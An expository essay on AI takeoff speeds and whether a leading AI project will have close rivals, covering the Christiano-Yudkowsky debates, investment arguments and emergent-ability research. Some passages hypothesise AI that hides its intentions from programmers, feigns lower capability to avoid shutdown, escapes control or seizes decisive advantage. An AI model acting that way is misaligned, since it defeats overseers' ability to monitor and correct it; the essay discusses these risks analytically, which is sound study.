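# Gradualism and Discontinuity in AI Takeoff: Will the Leading AI Project Have Close Rivals?

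## What gradualists and their opponents disagree about

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued about how that period will unfold since at least 2008. Gradualists think AI's abilities and effects will grow in steps small enough that each system closely resembles its predecessors and competitors. Their opponents expect a *discontinuity*, a jump in ability or effect much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time.

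Gradualists and their opponents disagree about whether, when some project, perhaps a company or a government laboratory, finishes an AI able to transform the world, anyone else will have one almost as good. Imagine all possible AI systems arranged in a *capability space*, where systems with similar abilities lie close together. Gradualists expect the new system to have *near neighbours*, existing systems that are only slightly less capable, and they expect some of these to belong to other people. Their opponents think it could have no near neighbours.

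### How the argument developed

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky framed this disagreement in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, now available as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades, while Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass human intelligence within a few years at most and perhaps within hours. "Foom" was the nickname for this rapid takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic version, in which a small team with very little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months.

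In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, he counted decades or centuries as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, published on 24 February 2018, Grace (2018) collected the reasons people had given for expecting a jump and found none of them very compelling. In *Takeoff speeds*, published the same day, Christiano (2018) argued that change would be gradual because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would matter almost as much.

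In 2021, partly in hours of live chat, Yudkowsky answered Christiano with cases such as the atomic bomb, where one more step seemed to change everything. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), noting that Christiano, by then the best-known gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Three claims that usually travel together

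Christiano's 2018 essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration. Each side of that contrast combines a claim about how suddenly AI improves with a claim about how widely the improvements are shared, and neither claim implies the other. For example, a breakthrough can spread to everyone in a week, and a single project can make smooth progress in secret. Giving three claims separate names removes much of the confusion in the debate.

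The *precursor claim* is that a slightly weaker system existed before the leading one, possibly in the same laboratory. The *rival claim* is that another project has a slightly weaker system at the same time as the leader. Suppose one laboratory trains a slightly better model every month for three years and publishes nothing. Every model after the first has a predecessor almost as good, so the precursor claim is true throughout, but the rival claim is false unless another project has kept pace.

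Matthew Barnett points out in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that rifles improved a little each decade, with no surprising leap, but nations rich enough to make them still held a large advantage over nations that were not. This is only a rough parallel to AI takeoff, because the countries that made rifles had one another as rivals.

The rival claim can also hold without the precursor claim. Suppose a researcher publishes a training method far better than anything before it, and two companies with similar computing power apply it in the same week. Each company has a close competitor from the first day, even though nobody had a slightly weaker system the month before.

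Another claim, the *effect claim*, is that a slightly weaker system has almost as much economic or military effect. This would be false of rockets, since one that reaches only 95 percent of the speed needed for a low orbit falls back. If one country built that rocket and another built one that reached full speed, their engineering would be nearly equal, but only the second country would have a satellite. The effect claim can also be true where no rival exists. If a single firm owns a secret translation program, last year's version might have earned nearly as much as this year's.

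A person can accept smooth technical progress and still expect one project to end up without close rivals, or expect several projects to be close and still think that the first to cross some threshold wins everything. Yudkowsky's disagreement with the gradualists is partly of this kind. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks progress can look gradual in hindsight, to someone who knows which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to people at the time. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which outsiders can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the same rate of growth changes society completely.

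The precursor claim also needs to specify a length of time to be worth arguing about. Otherwise, a version that finished training an hour earlier would count as a precursor, even though nobody could have done anything useful with it in that hour. Gradualists usually mean systems that existed for months or years, long enough for people to sell them, study them and react to them.

### Fast progress can still be continuous

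For years the two camps were called "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", which caused some confusion. Barnett prefers "continuous", meaning that development roughly matches what people would have predicted from past progress and no single project jumps far ahead. (His definition, too, combines a claim about the trend with a claim about rivals.) His example of change that was both quick and continuous is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, an early kind of AI image generator. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photographic. Each paper in between improved a little on the last and used more computing power.

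Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever had, before growth sped up further.

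AI Impacts applied the same ratio to historical growth, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. Estimates of ancient output are very rough, so these two cases are less certain than the finding that there were none later.

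In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated how long a continuous takeoff would take, starting from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ending with AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. He then simulated how quickly investment and AI's own contribution to research would provide that increase. The median result was about three years, even though the model had no jump built into it.

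Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) that a smooth takeoff might arrive sooner than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, moderately good AI speeds up AI research years before the end of the takeoff, and each improvement helps produce the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until late, so earlier progress moves at human pace. Raemon holds this view only weakly, as a guess about the average case, and it depends on people using the intermediate systems for research. He would like everyone to use the terms "smooth" and "sharp". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" draw the same distinction and are less likely to be mistaken for predictions about dates.

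Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on the quantity being measured. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose AI initially produces a thousandth of total output, and the amount it produces grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays constant. Total output is up by less than 1 percent after one year and about 10 percent after two. It has doubled after three years and is eleven times its starting level after four. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only the total would see little change for two years and then an explosion. This economy might well fail Christiano's test, even though there was no jump in the technology.

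His test also doesn't measure whether the leading project has close rivals. World output could double over four years because a thousand firms are using similar AI systems or because one firm is using the only good one.

### A lead in time and a gap in ability

The front-runner's advantage can mean either its *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next project, or the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the two projects at a given moment. The lead and the gap rise and fall together when progress is steady, but when progress accelerates, the gap can grow much larger even if the lead stays the same.

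If a leader's ability, on some scale, doubles every year and a follower is on exactly the same path six months behind, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If both double every month instead, the same six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. This larger gap would show up in a direct comparison of the two systems, but not in the dates when each laboratory passed a given milestone, which would still be six months apart.

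Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, once got this distinction wrong. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even in a gradual takeoff one project might pull far enough ahead to dominate the others. He imagined projects that discover ideas, keep some of them secret, and work faster the more ideas they have, so the project with the most secret ideas gains on the rest. He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had counted ideas in one step and years in another.

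His correction uses two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. The distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. At an acceleration of three metres per second squared, it is about 14 metres ahead when the second sets off and about 77 metres ahead seven seconds later.

But few projects get all their ideas from their own staff. Kokotajlo supposes that nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that anyone can use, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between the cars then still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Observers could therefore truthfully report in the same month that the leader was pulling away or that the follower was catching up, depending on whether they measured the lead in distance or in time.

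It is still unclear whether the power to dominate rivals depends on a lead in time or a lead in ideas. Kokotajlo originally reasoned from time. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could probably have conquered the rest, so if AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. When a reader asked whether such power should depend on the gap in ideas instead, he answered "Maybe" and said there was probably a better way to build the model. A lead measured in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast progress is during those months.

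### What hangs on the answer

The disagreement matters partly because safety plans depend on these claims. Developers worry about an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on them once they can no longer stop it. They could try to guarantee beforehand that no system will ever deceive anyone, or catch deceptive systems as they appear and shut them down. Barnett thinks the second approach is much more promising if progress is continuous, since each new AI would be only slightly more capable than the older ones, including those that monitor it. He expects failures in such a world to look like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's.

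This benefit depends only on the precursor claim. The same company can have both the slightly weaker system and the new one, so it doesn't matter whether any other company has anything similar. But researchers need enough time to study the weaker system, and it has to resemble its successor in the relevant respects. Tests on an AI slightly too weak to hide its intentions may be a poor guide to one that is just strong enough to hide them.

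Public warning depends on the effect claim, because voters and governments rarely read benchmark scores and will notice weaker systems only if those systems visibly change things. Alexander gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that this will happen. Regulators can keep a working technology out of use for years, as with self-driving cars, and an AI that expects people to switch it off has a motive to seem less capable than it is. In that case, progress inside the laboratories could be smooth while people outside saw almost none of it.

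Both the rival claim and the effect claim bear on whether anyone can check the leader, since a competitor with nearly equal AI might still be unable to stop the leader in a conflict. Kokotajlo summarizes a reassuring view he had often heard, that there will always be other projects with AI "only slightly less powerful" and that coalitions will form against the leader. He grants that something like this happened in the industrial era, when a handful of advanced nations kept one another in check and England failed to keep its new technology at home. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Grace thinks that a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though she considers it less likely.

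Close rivals do not obviously make the outcome safer. A project without them would have complete control, and Alexander notes that a sensible one could do everything right without first lobbying a government. If several projects are nearly level, he expects the usual muddle of political and economic competition, with many chances to influence the outcome but nobody able to decide it.

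## Why a slightly weaker system should come first

The best-known argument for near neighbours comes from *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay by Christiano. It would apply to bicycles or bridges as well as to AI. Set out as numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. For most things that people try to make, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full one. This supports the precursor claim.
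2. Many people are trying. This supports the rival claim.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable. This is the effect claim.
4. So somebody builds the slightly worse version before anybody builds the better one.

Christiano concludes that a slightly weaker AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the weaker AI will already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

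The premises depend on one another. A weaker version could be easy to build and still not exist if it had so little value that nobody would pay for it, so the precursor claim needs the premise about value as well as the one about ease. The number of people trying also matters, because any single project might skip the weaker version. If ten projects each had an even chance of skipping it and chose independently, the chance that all ten would skip it would be about one in a thousand. But projects whose researchers read the same papers and have the same blind spots don't choose independently, so ten of them may offer little more assurance than one.

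The conclusion also leaves open who builds the weaker version, which could be the leader itself.

In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano reduced this argument to two generalisations. Giant jumps are rare where many people are already making slow, steady progress, and many people will be trying wherever there is a lot of money to make. He called both typically true and said he was guessing that they would also hold for transformative AI.

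### A test based on world output

Christiano forecasts that world output will complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling starts, which makes the argument falsifiable. If the two periods could overlap, the forecast would be true of any growing economy, since output that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day.

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, successive doublings might last eight, four, two and one years. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this economy passes the test. If each doubling takes only a fifth as long as the last, a four-year doubling is followed by one of less than ten months. The first one-year doubling must then have begun before the four-year doubling ended, so the economy fails. For smooth acceleration of this kind, the dividing line is a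 ratio of one quarter. Christiano's companion forecast of an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also quotes, uses the same ratio.

Christiano was arguing against a picture in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent. When the two men discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't his picture, because he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. But if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling of output, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. So they do disagree about the forecast, even though Yudkowsky thinks output is an odd thing to forecast.

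World output depends on how people use AI, which can differ greatly from what AI is able to do. Suppose a laboratory went overnight from having nothing useful to having an AI that could do half of all office work, and businesses then took eight years to install it. Ability would have jumped, but output might grow gradually enough to pass the test. Or suppose a laboratory improved its AI a little every month for ten years, while the law kept anyone from using it until the last version was strong enough to ignore the law. Ability would have risen smoothly, but output would fail the test. Davidson's measure, the subject of *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, tracks AI ability, whether or not anyone uses it.

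Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend whatever happens to AI's ability. During the Covid pandemic, he gave the example of vaccines. People could already design one in a day, and most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that did the design in an hour would barely change when anyone got vaccinated. He thinks regulation also accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and stops people from building houses. Christiano replied that AI could still improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He said some countries might refuse to build them, but the whole world probably wouldn't. If Christiano's forecast fails, that will be evidence against the effect claim, or perhaps only against his optimism about regulators, but it won't show that the leading AI had no precursor.

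### Half the money, six months earlier

The essay also makes the argument in terms of investors. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train one that would only transform the world, because the backers would have earned six months of enormous profits.

If X is $10 billion and the $5 billion system would have earned $12 billion in its six months, its backers would have more than doubled their money. The same reasoning applies to that system, since somebody could have trained a $2.5 billion one six months before it. If each step back cuts the six months' earnings to a quarter, the $2.5 billion system would have earned $3 billion, enough to make a profit, while a $1.25 billion system before it would have earned $750 million and made a loss. The $10 billion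 system would then have two profitable predecessors, and the world would get a year of warning. These figures are invented, and different ones would lengthen or shorten the warning. If the $5 billion system would have earned only $100 million, nobody would have built it for profit, and the $10 billion system would arrive without a predecessor of half its size.

"Slightly weaker" also covers quite a large difference here. Christiano guessed in the November discussion that a year of software progress is worth about as much as doubling the hardware. If so, starting six months earlier divides effective compute by about 1.4, and halving the budget divides it by another 2, so the earlier system has only about 35 percent as much. The investment makes sense only if the effect claim holds across this nearly threefold gap.

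The argument also has a military version. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, then somebody could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the later owner's possessions. This part of the essay bears most directly on whether one project could end up without close rivals.

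All of this assumes that investors will recognise, six months early, that half the money would buy something useful. Yudkowsky thinks people often miss such chances. A great deal of money might go into AI but little into the method that matters, so somebody could spend $1 billion on that method before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano accepts that it may not be obvious whether a field is about to become profitable, but he expects speculative investment to grow with the stakes.

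Someone must also have the capital to build the slightly weaker system. In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A project could then have ten times the budget of any project from the year before, and its predecessors might not be close to it in capability.

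Six months of profit also requires customers within six months. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose technology could drive a car but would not get permission to sell it until a few years after the world had ended. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use already, so the question was whether the improvements could reach those cars too. He had also said that wide adoption needn't involve many people. Google was already about 1 percent of the US economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would be more like 10 or 20 percent. These points address slow customers, but not owners who are afraid to use the system. Yudkowsky thinks the essay assumes the owners can control it. In his view, an AI able to transform the world quickly against official resistance would be close to one that could escape control, and sensible owners would hold it back.

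Competition discourages a project from holding back a profitable system, because somebody else may sell one first, but it also reduces the profits that, on this argument, attract investors. Yudkowsky pointed out that if several firms sell similar AI, they may earn much less than it is worth to their customers. Heavy investment also doesn't guarantee that rivals catch up. He mentioned TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which in 2021 had an advantage that no other firm shared, as Intel had before it. Chips improve by a long series of steps, so this case is consistent with the precursor claim, but it counts against the rival claim. Christiano agreed that a firm could still pull ahead in an industry that invests hundreds of billions, but thought it would be hard.

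Yudkowsky granted part of the conclusion. Somebody might sell flawless machine translation for six months and make a lot of money. That would satisfy the investors, but it wouldn't come close to doubling world output, and he didn't see how it would save anyone.

### Why leaders rarely leap

A single missing technique can keep an AI from working. Yudkowsky gave the example of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network so that it trains more reliably. Christiano replied that such things happen "all the time" to individual projects but not at the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

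A lagging project that adopts a known technique gets its full benefit and roughly catches up with its competitors. A leader can gain only from techniques that nobody else has found. If many people have been searching, they have probably found most of the techniques with large and obvious benefits, and the rest are more likely to have small ones. So when a project's results improve tenfold in a week, a likely explanation is that it had been far behind.

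How reassuring this argument is depends on how many people have been searching. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a leap at the frontier is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Christiano thinks such leaps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem on which an individual programmer had set the standard, and he puts the size of this one at a few years of ordinary progress. Yudkowsky replied that companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. He thinks advances very often come from areas with too little investment to guarantee that two groups are doing the same thing.

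In November Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a more recent case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first said that, if the reports were right, EfficientZero falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He later shared an outside estimate that the most data-efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

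Christiano was not very surprised. He guessed that this kind of learning had become about four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so another fourfold gain was within the usual range. A smaller academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and simply combining that group's method with MuZero's would have beaten that record by a good margin.

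If, as Christiano argued, a fourfold jump is unsurprising because few people were working on the problem, then gradualism about powerful AI requires powerful AI to come out of a crowded field. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on this assumption, and Christiano said it definitely depended on something like it. He ranked several fields by how crowded they were, from EfficientZero's area, through language modelling in 2021, to computer vision in 2021, and expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a far more crowded field than any of these. He noted that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller as a field than semiconductors.

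He also said that big applications of AI would seriously challenge his view if they came from clever insights in uncrowded fields. If the Atari paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, he would have been surprised "for real". This is a fair test, but people can disagree about where one field ends and another begins. Computer Go, for example, looks nearly deserted if the field is Go programs but crowded if the field is software.

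A newcomer that improves faster than the leader could also cause a sudden jump at the frontier if it stayed out of sight until it was well ahead. Christiano expects that newcomers will usually appear while their systems are still slightly worse than the best existing one.

### How long before, and did anyone use it?

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint is that the argument's premises can be true without supporting its conclusion. For instance, saying that a weaker system will come before a stronger one doesn't specify how long before. He notes that an almost critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its programmers will come before one that can hide all of it, but this could be only two hours earlier. The earlier AI would also do nothing suspicious in those two hours, to avoid getting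 caught.

He is right that the premise about ease doesn't determine how much earlier the weaker version comes. If the better version needs twice as much effective compute, the weaker version comes one doubling time earlier, which could be a year or a week depending on how fast effective compute grows. The investment argument does give a figure of six months, but only by assuming that progress is slow enough for half the money to buy something useful at that date.

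Christiano replied that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the final one. If the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have got there first. He also asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it doubles its capability every ten seconds, if it could already have overtaken them when doubling took a year. This argument is good wherever a slower version of the same process exists, but weaker where none does. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out when the pile is slightly below critical.

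A precursor can also exist for years without having any effect because nobody uses it. Yudkowsky expects AI prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, and he thinks the dangerous system could be a strange prototype whose earlier versions were useless or never left the laboratory. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Yudkowsky also distinguished prototypes from available products when discussing Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He said it was far better than the previous one, then explained that by "previous" he meant the last one people could use, not earlier prototypes inside OpenAI.

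Christiano doesn't believe in "weird powerful prototypes". He expects each doubling in size, or each year of research, to make a system somewhat more useful, so he thinks a discontinuity depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal. He thought people had built Codex somewhat before that point. He would be surprised if a given amount of research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but not if one hand-picked success returned ten times its cost. He argued that if prototypes often went straight from useless to momentous, this should already have happened in some ordinary industries. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that regulation keeps such prototypes from earning much, which also makes them harder to find in the economic record.

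He also objected that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95 percent of the later system's ability. AlphaGo, he said, added very little to existing AI technique but still broke the trend in Go performance. He argued too that 95 percent of the ability doesn't guarantee even 10 percent of the effect. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. These examples are weaker than they look, because an online marketplace or a currency becomes more useful as more people use it, so a small advantage can win nearly the whole market. They show that a close predecessor can fail commercially, which counts more against the idea that similar ability brings similar effects than against smooth progress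 in technology.

Christiano replied to the point about ingredients that he had no strong view on whether earlier systems would contain 90 percent of the technology, and that his claim was about what they could do. This answers the point, because systems can have similar abilities however they were built. But it leaves him without the easiest way to show that a system with nearly the same abilities must exist. Even if 19 of 20 insights are already in use, we can't infer that such a system exists, because the 19 may not work without the twentieth.

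Yudkowsky also objected to where the essay places the burden of proof. The essay treats smooth change as the default and looks for reasons why each argument for a jump might fail. Someone could equally assume a fast takeoff and look for holes in the arguments for a slow one. Christiano defends the default by saying that technology has usually changed smoothly, a claim about history that logical argument can't settle.

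### Which premises survive

The premise that a worse version is easier to build is the strongest. Yudkowsky offers no case in which the weaker version was harder to build. He says people will always be able to look back and find precursors, but he denies that the precursors will last long or do much. So it is reasonable to expect a slightly weaker system first, but the argument alone doesn't show whether it will come an hour or a year earlier.

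The number of people working on a problem varies by field and over time. Christiano explained EfficientZero by saying that few people had worked on the problem, so he can't also assume that every field is crowded. The premise that many people are trying to build powerful AI has to rest on counts of projects and funding. Even a crowded field may have one firm in front, as chipmaking did, so the claim that the leader will have close rivals needs separate evidence about how quickly others catch up.

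The most doubtful premise is that the weaker version is almost as valuable. Christiano relies on it both for the doubling of world output and for the investors' six months of profit. His main support is that developers will be trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science when it produced the large gap between chimpanzees and humans. Trying hard to make AI useful does make useful intermediate versions more likely. But if a design is useless until the last piece is in place, its builders will have nothing to sell before then, however strong the demand.

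## How small improvements can have sudden effects

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 38,000. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will succeed in about 37 percent of its attempts, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is roughly 0.37. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed in about 90 percent of them.

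| Steps done correctly | 100-step tasks finished | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Each row's error rate is a tenth of the previous row's. Testing the AI only on 100-step tasks would show it failing, then improving suddenly, then changing little, even though the length of task it finishes half the time grows tenfold at every stage. That length, shown in the last column, is ln(0.5)/ln(p), a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives for an AI that succeeds at each step with the same probability p and never repairs a mistake.

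Even a large jump in the share of tasks an AI can finish takes several years if the underlying improvement is steady. If the error rate per step starts at 5 percent and halves every year, the share of 100-step tasks finished rises from 0.6 percent to 8, 28, 53 and 73 percent in successive years. A rival one year behind would look far behind at first, with about a thirteenth of the leader's success rate, but two years later it would finish 28 percent of tasks to the leader's 53 percent.

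This arithmetic counts against the effect claim, since two AIs with nearly the same accuracy per step can differ greatly in what they finish. It doesn't count against the precursor claim, because an AI that improves steadily passes through 99 percent accuracy on its way to 99.9 percent.

### Whether AI systems really fail this way

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how long people need for each of about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how often AI agents complete them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Tasks it could complete 99 percent of the time would be about a seventieth as long.

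METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports task lengths at 80 percent reliability that are four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. The lengths at both levels were doubling roughly every seven months. Ord calculates that at that pace, an AI would need about four years to go from 50 to 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length. A buyer who needs 99 percent reliability would find AI useless for those tasks throughout that period, but anyone tracking the 50 percent figure would have years of notice.

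Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. The wrong totals did not have this effect on "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

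The researchers also measured how many steps thinking models could carry out in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the formula held exactly, those lengths would correspond to 99.97 and 99.84 percent accuracy per step. The rival companies' models would then be almost equal in accuracy per step, even though GPT-5 could carry out nearly five times as many steps. The task was only adding up small numbers, so we can't infer from it how far apart the companies were in general.

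Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate and now thinks an agent's chance of failing declines as a task goes on, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Zhao objects that data like METR's can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the attempts that last longer are mostly at easy tasks, and the average failure rate drops even if the rate for each task never changes. In four experiments with two models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Real tasks therefore follow the arithmetic only loosely. Longer tasks can be harder from the beginning, which increases the difference in success rates between short and long tasks, while an AI's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes reduces it.

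### Emergent abilities in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. It calls them "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

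One striking example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, because it was larger. If important abilities arrive like this, a project that trains a somewhat larger model could gain an ability its rivals lack completely, and it might not know beforehand that it would.

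*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. An exact match on a five-digit sum requires the model to get all five digits right, so it is a shorter version of the chains in the table above.

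"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols were wrong, and the apparent jump in ability turned into a smooth improvement with model size. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the paper also added more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. It also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, only by choosing a suitable pass mark.

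Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that every jump was an illusion. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, but they doubted that this fully explained the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports that doubt. On two large multiple-choice exams, models improved abruptly once their error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, even under scores that gave partial credit for the probability a model assigned to the right answer.

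More recently, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting conditions. They then tested the networks on adding longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that could do this and those that couldn't, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous score. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but someone training only one network at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump. The researchers did find that highly successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, though most networks of that size still failed.

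Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed tiny for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, but it usually came sooner in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability.

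A single network can gain an ability suddenly, even under a fair score, while the odds of gaining it change smoothly with size. Two laboratories might train identically designed models and get different results by luck. The unlucky one could train again or use a slightly larger model, although either could be expensive. These experiments tested narrow skills in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, whereas a leading model's usefulness depends on many skills. If the model gains those skills at different times, its overall usefulness can rise smoothly.

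Zhang, Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that it does in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of computation. Limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2 percent. The main exception was mathematical reasoning, where the attainable score kept rising for the same computation.

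A new method can also cause a jump without any change in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. But anyone who heard about this method could use it the same day. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

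### When only the finished task counts

A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter, because some real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a buyer who wants a working program is in effect marking by exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgement has sharp thresholds. A smooth curve for wrong digits is a good guide to when an ability will arrive, but in tasks such as bank transfers, a nearly correct result isn't useful.

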